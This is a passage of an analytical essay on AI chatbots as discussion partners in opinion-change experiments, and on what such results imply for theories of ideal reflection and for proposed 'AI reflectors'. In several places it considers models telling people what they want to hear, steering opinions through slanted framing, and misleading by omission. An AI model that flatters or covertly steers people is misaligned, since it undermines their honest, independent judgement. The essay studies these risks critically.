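In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, talked with one of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 or Llama 4 Scout) and rated the proposals again. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each person to discuss the topic, with a three-in-four probability, or to chat about travel instead. They wanted to observe the models' default behaviour, so their only instruction in the system prompt for the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Participants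 could edit a ready-made opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

Afterwards, 44% of the people who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On the 0–10 scale, their ratings moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction for the American policy proposals and 1.30 points for the chatbot proposals. Some of that movement is noise, but views shifted significantly compared with the travel group.

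The main test compared each proposal's average shift in support in the polls with its average shift after the AI conversations. Proposals that gained more support in a poll also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. The association was significant for both the American policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). If these p-values come from simple correlations that treat every proposal as independent, the correlations are about 0.4, and the polls' shifts would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the shifts after the AI conversations. The underlying relationship is probably stronger, because sampling noise in both sets of averages weakens the measured correlation.

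Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26) and concluded that discussing the topic produced the resemblance. This is plausible, but the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, while about 255 people discussed each topic. The travel group's averages were about 1.7 times as noisy, which would have weakened any measured association.

The association also held within political party groups. For the chatbot proposals, it held among people with different starting opinions too. The published data did not allow that comparison for the other polls.

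The six models shifted opinion in similar ways, much as different model families introduced similar slants when they edited text. Only one of the 12 topics, targets for cutting emissions, showed a significant difference between models (p = 0.01), and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a guess based on the average changes, the 95% interval for the gap between two models on one proposal would extend about 0.6 points either way. The models could therefore have differed noticeably on particular proposals. Participants rated their conversations with GPT-5 lower than those with the other models on most measures.

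The clearest difference between the AI conversations and the original polls was in the spread of opinion, whose standard deviation fell by about 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The rise was significant, but its difference from the change in the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). On the American policy proposals, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations.

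The researchers suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll meet political opponents, whereas a chatbot acting as a discussion partner may never argue hard for the other side. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation between two sets of opinion shifts measures whether the proposals come in the same order, not whether the shifts match. Suppose support for three proposals rises by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points in a poll, but falls by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points after conversations with an AI. The correlation is perfect because each AI shift equals the poll shift minus 0.8, even though every proposal moved in the opposite direction. Even when most shifts match, a correlation of 0.4 means that shifts on individual proposals can still differ widely.

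Hewitt and colleagues recommend looking closely at any such gap, especially one that benefits the company behind the model. Their benchmark includes topics where AI companies have a direct interest in public opinion, such as chatbots' use of personal data.

The 65 proposals also amount to fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence, because some of them overlap. Three ask about ranked-choice voting, for local, state and congressional elections. Twelve of the 29 American policy proposals come from a single 2021 poll on climate and energy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that opinion in that poll changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. If the chatbots made people generally more supportive of clean energy, that one shared shift could account for much of the association. Unless the analysis allowed for such clusters,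 its p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

The models and the briefings may also have drawn on the same sources. Briefing writers consult experts and official reports, and developers train models on much of the same material. The models are also newer than the polls, so their training text may include the briefings and the published results. If both passed on the same accurate facts, the resemblance is reassuring. But a comparison with the polls could not reveal an error or slant shared by both.

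A matching shift also doesn't show that people had good reasons for it. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and balance. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have shifted in much the same way after deliberating.

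### Whether people change places

DeliberationBench compares average shifts, which can be the same even when individuals change very differently. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8. After one discussion they would answer 3, 5, 7 and 9, but after a different one they would answer 5, 3, 9 and 7. Either discussion raises the average from 5 to 6 and leaves the spread unchanged. The first raises everyone's rating by one point, while the second raises Ann's and Cara's by three and lowers Ben's and Dan's by one, which puts Ann above Ben and Cara above Dan.

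Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call the second kind of change opinion mixing. They measure it with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The first discussion leaves all six pairs in order, so τ is 1. The second reverses two of the six, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The researchers break ties at random, in the same way before and after each discussion.

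They applied the measure to two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants from four countries. Its American participants supplied the chatbot data for DeliberationBench. In both polls, organisers randomly assigned other people to a control group that only answered the two surveys. The share of reversed pairs in the table is (1 − τ) / 2.

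| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, surveys only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs in reversed order | 37.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberation reordered opinions more than the surveys alone did on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. The effect was consistent but small, at two or three extra reversals in every hundred pairs. Most of the reordering also occurred among people who had not deliberated, presumably because many of them had no settled opinion about moderators in virtual worlds.

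Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together. But they calculate τ across the whole sample, so groups that each conformed to their own consensus could also produce mixing. If everyone in one small group moves up two points and everyone in another moves down two, many people change places in the sample even though nobody changes places within a group. Calculating τ within each group would help to separate these explanations.

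The variance figures suggest that discussion does not explain every fall in disagreement. The control groups converged slightly on nearly every question because organisers asked them twice. In 2022, the people who deliberated converged less than the controls, and on 28 questions they ended up further apart than they began.

In a third poll, held in 2021, Goyal and colleagues could link what people said to how their group's opinions changed. The 617 participants came from American colleges and met in 116 groups. Language models coded 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average statement was half a point more supportive, average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the 0–10 scale, and by about 0.6 points more among people who had said nothing about that proposal. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples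 or anecdotes, but the novelty of their points made no detectable difference.

The researchers do not claim that the supportive statements caused these changes. The briefing could have changed people's minds before the discussion and led them to speak in favour. People who only listened had read the same briefing, so it could have changed their minds too.

Hewitt and colleagues recorded each person's ratings before and after, so the same measure could show whether AI conversations also change how people rank relative to one another. If a chatbot raised everyone's rating by half a point, it could match a poll's average exactly but leave people in the same order.

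### How much moderators, group members and briefings matter

A poll is a poor standard for judging AI if another moderator or a different mix of people would have changed its result. Stanford's automated platform moderated the 2021 climate poll and the 2023 chatbot poll, which together supplied 48 of the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench. The platform gives each speaker up to 45 seconds and prompts the group to say whether it is ready to move on.

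Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for signs that social pressure drives the results of deliberation. They examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. Opinions within a group moved closer together in 59.5% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4% of cases. They moved towards the initial views of men, richer people or better-educated people slightly less than half the time, so none of these participants had a general advantage. A particular group could still have changed its members' opinions a lot, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages.

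An experiment in Tanzania is better suited to detecting such pulls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports on a national deliberative poll held in 2015 about what to do with newly discovered natural gas. The researchers randomly assigned 370 participants to groups of about 15, and each group to a facilitator whose opinions they had recorded. Compared with the control group, people invited to the two-day event became 0.27 standard deviations more favourable to exporting the gas and 0.29 standard deviations less favourable to handing out the revenue as cash.

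The facilitator's view of a policy made almost no difference to participants' final support for it. For each standard deviation increase in the facilitator's support, participants' final support was 0.02 standard deviations higher (95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.07). In one of two further checks, summaries of the discussion leaned away from the facilitator's view.

The estimates for other group members are much less precise. For cash payments, the data are consistent with a group finishing up to 0.57 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation by which the other members started higher. But random groups of 15 start with similar averages, typically within about 0.27 standard deviations of the overall average, so even an effect of 0.57 would shift a typical group by only about 0.15 standard deviations. If people chose their own groups, the starting averages might differ more,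 and the shifts could be larger.

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports a trial in São Tomé and Príncipe in which groups discussed how to spend oil money. By Sandefur and colleagues' account, the group leaders largely drove the results. Sandefur and colleagues, by contrast, designed their event to prevent this. They trained facilitators to encourage people to speak but to express no opinions themselves, sought no consensus and collected final views in private. Their result therefore shows that a facilitator's private opinion hardly matters under such strict rules. It is less informative about an active facilitator, such as the talkative AI in the charity trial.

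The Tanzanian experiment also tested whether information alone would change people's minds. About 300 people watched the same half-hour video about the gas as the participants but were not invited to the event. They learned something, but their policy views did not change detectably, and the data rule out average effects larger than about 0.16 standard deviations. The event combined group discussion with questions to experts, so the comparison does not show which of these changed people's minds.

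Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, reached a similar conclusion in New Haven, Connecticut. Half of their participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first and an airport expansion second, and the other half did the reverse. This helps to separate the effect of discussing an issue from that of the invitation and briefing, which everyone had received. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, discussion produced most of the change on revenue sharing. It had a smaller effect on views of the airport, probably because people had already heard a lot about it.

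Fishkin holds the trademark on deliberative polling and co-wrote the Tanzanian, New Haven and 21-poll studies, so replications by outsiders would be valuable. The Tanzanian team did register its outcome measures in advance and publish its data.

Neither the Tanzanian nor the New Haven experiment gave different groups different briefings, so neither shows how much a slanted briefing would change a poll's result. This matters for the climate poll, where nearly every shift was in the same direction. The evidence may have favoured climate action, or the briefing may have presented that side better. Giving two random samples briefings by different authors would help settle the question.

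The facilitator result offers a rough yardstick for AI. At most, a human facilitator's opinion seems to have moved Tanzanian participants by about 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference. Jakesch and colleagues' two slanted writing assistants left people about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and reversing the position assigned to GPT-4o in the feminism trial moved people by about half the typical spread of opinion. But those systems promoted a side, while the facilitators had instructions to keep their opinions to themselves. Human moderators who argue for a side would be a closer comparison, but the rules of a deliberative poll forbid that.

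## What these studies imply about ideal reflection

Deliberative polls are based on the idea that informed opinion is a better guide than offhand answers. Theories of ideal reflection go further and hold that what a person really values is what they would value after reflecting under ideal conditions. If a mediator's design affects the conclusions people reach, these theories need either a way to choose between mediators or a reason to think the choice wouldn't matter under ideal conditions.

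### What a better-informed self would want

The simplest cases involve a factual mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

Full-information accounts extend this thought to a person's good as a whole. As Dale Dorsey summarises the idea in a talk abstract, a person's good depends on what they would desire with full information or full experience, not on what they desire now. Richard Brandt described a procedure for finding this out in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). People repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible, and the desires that survive count as rational.

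Fred's case is easy because the new fact changes only his belief about where to find something he already wants. Choosing between whole ways of life is harder. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), objected that nobody could hold all the necessary information at once. Knowing what a life is like usually takes living it, and living one life can change how a person experiences the next. Someone who has lived in a big city can no longer experience village life as a person who has known nothing else does. If someone forgot each life before starting the next, they would eventually have to recover all the memories together, and it is unclear why their reaction at that moment should have any special authority.

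Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A person may have no single point of view from which to compare all their possible lives fairly. Someone changed enough to take everything in might be too different for their preferences to settle what is good for the original person.

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires less. People start from moral judgements that they made calmly and with nothing to gain, compare them with general principles, and adjust one or the other until they fit. In the more demanding version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls used the method to justify principles of justice, not to define what a person values. He left open whether the equilibrium would be unique, allowing that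 it might depend on the starting judgements or the course of reflection.

Yudkowsky himself proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. He calls this their coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would pursue goals on which its predictions for different people strongly agree. It should trust a prediction less when spread, muddle or distance is high. Spread is high when someone's thinking could lead to several different conclusions. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

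### From mediator effects to several endpoints

One can turn the trial results into an argument that ideal reflection has no single outcome:

1. People who reflect take up considerations in some order and under some description, often with a partner.
2. Changing the order, the description or the partner can change the endpoint.
3. The requirement that reflection be careful and informed does not pick out one order, description or partner.
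4. So ideal reflection may lead the same person to different endpoints, in which case it does not fix a single set of values.

The trials support step 2 unevenly. The evidence is strongest for the effect of the conversation partner, since reversing the side the AI took changed people's positions on feminism and their belief in conspiracy theories. There is little evidence for the effect of order, and the closest result comes from conversations about conspiracy theories that differed in more than their order. A strict test of path dependence would also hold the facts fixed, which none of these trials did.

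Reflecting alone doesn't avoid the problem. In Li and colleagues' trial, people who answered reflection questions in writing held slightly more extreme positions afterwards than people who had watched an irrelevant video (d = 0.14, p = 0.041). This was one of 18 exploratory comparisons, and about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. But it fits a theory the researchers discuss, that people reasoning alone tend to collect support for what they already think and need other people's objections to correct them. Yudkowsky also rules out having the AI predict who someone would become if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

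### What brief sessions with ordinary people can show

A defender can reply that the trials tested the wrong thing, because a ten-minute chat with a paid participant is nothing like ideal reflection. Much of this reply is right, since many of the shifts probably came from things that ideal conditions would remove. Anchoring on a number depends on limited attention. In the largest persuasion experiments, much of the movement seems to have come from factual claims, and someone who already knew all the facts would learn nothing from them. The shift in value priorities, which matters most here, was modest and had mostly faded within minutes. The trials therefore only weakly support step 2 in the form the argument needs.

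But this reply has a cost. The more a defender idealises the person who reflects, the less the trials apply and the more Rosati's objection does. A version of someone who never tires, forgets nothing and has sampled every available life might be immune to a chatbot's choice of examples. That version might also want things the actual person finds incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would let such distant selves object to an action fairly easily, but he would demand much more agreement before the AI did something positive on their advice. (Later in the same essay he suggests that this rule may not belong in the AI's starting design.)

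The trials also matter in practice because nobody can carry out ideal reflection, so anyone who claims to know its outcome has to estimate it from reflection that people can do. If a company's chatbot interviews someone for an hour and reports what they would value on reflection, the chatbot's design can directly affect that report.

### Whether ideal reflection can exclude manipulation

It is also hard to define manipulation without relying on the values that reflection is supposed to reveal. Defenders of ideal reflection face this problem if they argue that evidence from slanted mediators doesn't count against it because ideal reflection excludes manipulation by definition.

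A ban on false statements is the least controversial rule, but it does not stop an AI from misleading people by omission. If the AI must also give all the relevant facts, someone has to decide which facts those are, and people who disagree about a moral verdict will often disagree about this too. Even an AI that included every fact would have to choose how to present each one. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988), pointed out that people can represent the same fact in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and react differently to each.

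Another rule would exclude any influence that could just as easily have led the person to the opposite view. This rule captures much of what seems wrong with an AI that can talk people into or out of a conspiracy theory, but it excludes too much. A pupil who comes to love music through a gifted teacher might have loved chess instead if the teacher had taught that, and few people would say the teacher manipulated the pupil.

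Brandt tried to describe the right conditions for reflection without using values. His procedure, which he called value-free reflection, excludes the influence of a speaker's prestige, evaluative language, and rewards or punishments. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots followed similar restrictions, yet people's priorities shifted. Brandt's restrictions also aren't neutral. Someone from a religious tradition may see deferring to a wise elder as part of reflecting well, and a friend who calls a plan cruel is using evaluative language but may be helping.

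Any such list needs a justification. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* notes that philosophers who ground normative facts in people's responses usually privilege some responses rather than counting all actual ones. We prefer a thermometer reading taken in the shade because it gives the air temperature more accurately. Someone who thinks that reflection makes things valuable, rather than detecting value that was already there, cannot give the same kind of reason for preferring calm responses to excited ones.

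A person's own standards may not settle which kind of reflection is ideal. Yudkowsky appeals to those standards when he says the AI should count only the desires that people would want it to count. But the standards someone holds today may be confused, or a product of their last conversation. Using the standards they would hold after ideal reflection requires already knowing which reflection is ideal. Two kinds of reflection could also each lead the person to approve of that kind and reject the other.

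Some mediators are still better than others, and people can agree, for good reasons, to require honesty, balance and disclosure. But those requirements build values into the definition of ideal reflection from the start, so the outcome of reflection depends partly on those values.

### What participants' approval can settle

Organisers could instead rely on participants' judgment, asking them afterwards whether the process was fair and whether the result reflects their own views. This would help organisers catch a chatbot that people found pushy or a summary that they didn't recognise. But it wouldn't help them choose between two mediators if people approve of whichever one they used. Participants in an experiment on conspiracy theories rated the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it had argued, and most people in the charity trial preferred having a facilitator even though the facilitators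 may have steered them.

Asking people for approval in advance avoids this circularity, but they cannot easily judge considerations they have not yet encountered. Warning them may not protect them either, since warnings did not reduce the effect of slanted writing suggestions.

In a stricter test, researchers would randomly assign people to one of two mediators, record what they value, then have them talk with the other mediator and ask which conversation they trust more. If most people preferred the same mediator regardless of which they met first, that would be some evidence in its favour. If most people preferred whichever mediator they met first, their preference would reflect the order more than the mediators themselves. Even a consistent preference for one mediator would show only which one people favour after hearing both, and they might favour it just because it is very persuasive.

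### Whether longer reflection would converge

People who reflect by different routes may eventually agree, which is a reasonable hope for factual beliefs. Two people with different guesses about how often a coin lands heads will come to agree closely after watching enough of the same tosses, provided neither ruled out the truth at the start. Values have no obvious counterpart to the tosses, unless some values are correct whatever anyone thinks. In that case, ideal reflection would be a way to find the correct values, not what makes them correct.

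The trials offer mixed hints about whether reflection leads people's values to converge. The shift in value priorities faded, while some changes in moral judgements seem to have lasted. The fading doesn't show convergence through reflection, because people may have stopped thinking about what the AI had raised. AI conversations may resemble deliberative polls because different careful processes lead people to similar views, but shared sources could also explain the resemblance.

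A gap between two routes can shrink without disappearing. Suppose that different mediators leave two similar people 1 point apart. Part of this gap, c, comes from weighing the same considerations differently and does not change. The rest comes from missing information, and each week of further reflection removes half of what is left of it. After n weeks,

gap = c + (1 − c) × 0.5ⁿ

If c is 0, the gap after four weeks is about 0.06 points. If c is 0.3, it is about 0.34 points and will never fall below 0.3. After one week, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.65 points, so a short study could easily fail to distinguish them.

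People can continue to weigh considerations differently even when they agree on everything else. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example from voting. Four voters rank three candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, b beats a by nine points to eight. The seven voters could also represent seven considerations in one person's mind. More thought could make each ranking clearer without showing which way of counting is right.

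Early differences can also grow. Someone who comes to value ambition slightly more may seek out ambitious friends, who then influence what that person thinks about next. Nobody has followed participants long enough to learn whether this divergence is more common than convergence.

### Accepting more than one endpoint

Yudkowsky thinks that different reasonable starting designs might lead the AI to different stable definitions of what people want, each the best by its own standard. He would accept any of them if the result is a good place to live. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait. He also concedes that the programmers' choices could make a huge difference, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

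A theory that allows several endpoints can still settle some questions. It can count one option as better for a person than another only if that option is better at every acceptable endpoint. Suppose reflection might lead someone to prefer teaching to law or law to teaching, but would put sales last either way. The theory then rules out sales as the best choice and leaves the person to choose between teaching and law.

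This is probably the most convincing reply, because it gives up only the claim to a single answer. But mediator design could still do harm. A designer could tip this person towards law and truthfully say that the person had reached the decision by an acceptable route, but not that they had discovered the only career that fits their real values. The reply also needs a test of which endpoints are acceptable, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation. If the test accepts very different endpoints, the theory may not settle much.

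### The case for AI reflectors

Revel and Pénigaud take a similar position about groups in an early version of *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2026). They think the will of the people does not exist independently of the procedures that measure it. Secret ballots protect voters from pressure, while public ballots make voters answerable to each other. The two may give different results, and neither result is the real will. They argue that AI could still help people understand what they and others want.

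The proposed tool, called an AI reflector, first talks with each person privately about an open question, then writes a summary of where people agree and where their differences cannot be reconciled. Participants can answer in their own words instead of choosing from a pollster's list. Confident or high-status speakers cannot dominate. Many more people could take part than in a citizens' assembly, where organisers choose the experts and set the pace of debate.

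Li and colleagues, including Revel, tested only the private conversation. Their AI was more restrained than the one Revel and Pénigaud propose, which may offer arguments, testimonies and contradictory facts. The trial gives the idea some support. People who talked with the AI reported slightly more empathy with opponents (d = 0.15) and a slightly better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than people who reflected in writing.

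Revel and Pénigaud compare the summary to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. They do not want governments to treat the summary as a binding decision. They think it gains legitimacy only if people can make sense of it and freely accept it as their own.

This reliance on acceptance is the proposal's main weakness. If the private conversation shapes people's views, it can also shape whether they accept the summary, so their acceptance does not show that the AI left them free to think for themselves. An AI that picks which testimony to offer, or which assumption to question, is framing the issue, although Revel and Pénigaud's comparison of methods lists framing as heavy in polls and "none" in AI reflectors. Outsiders will find this framing harder to inspect than the wording of a survey question. A single reflector could also bring the same slant to every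 conversation in a country, whereas in ordinary life people talk with many partners whose influences may partly cancel out.

Revel and Pénigaud recognise much of this danger. They worry that people will rely too heavily on the AI or give in to its objections. They suggest that human facilitators, who know how to spot pressure and one-sided argument, should help evaluate the AI. They also ask how to ensure that independent providers exist. Because they do not claim to uncover a will that was already there, finding that reflection can have several endpoints would not refute them.

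It would, however, affect what organisers should publish. They could randomly assign participants to reflectors that ask different questions, and publish the summaries side by side. Differences larger than expected by chance would show how much the design had contributed. Agreement would be reassuring only if the reflectors were independent.
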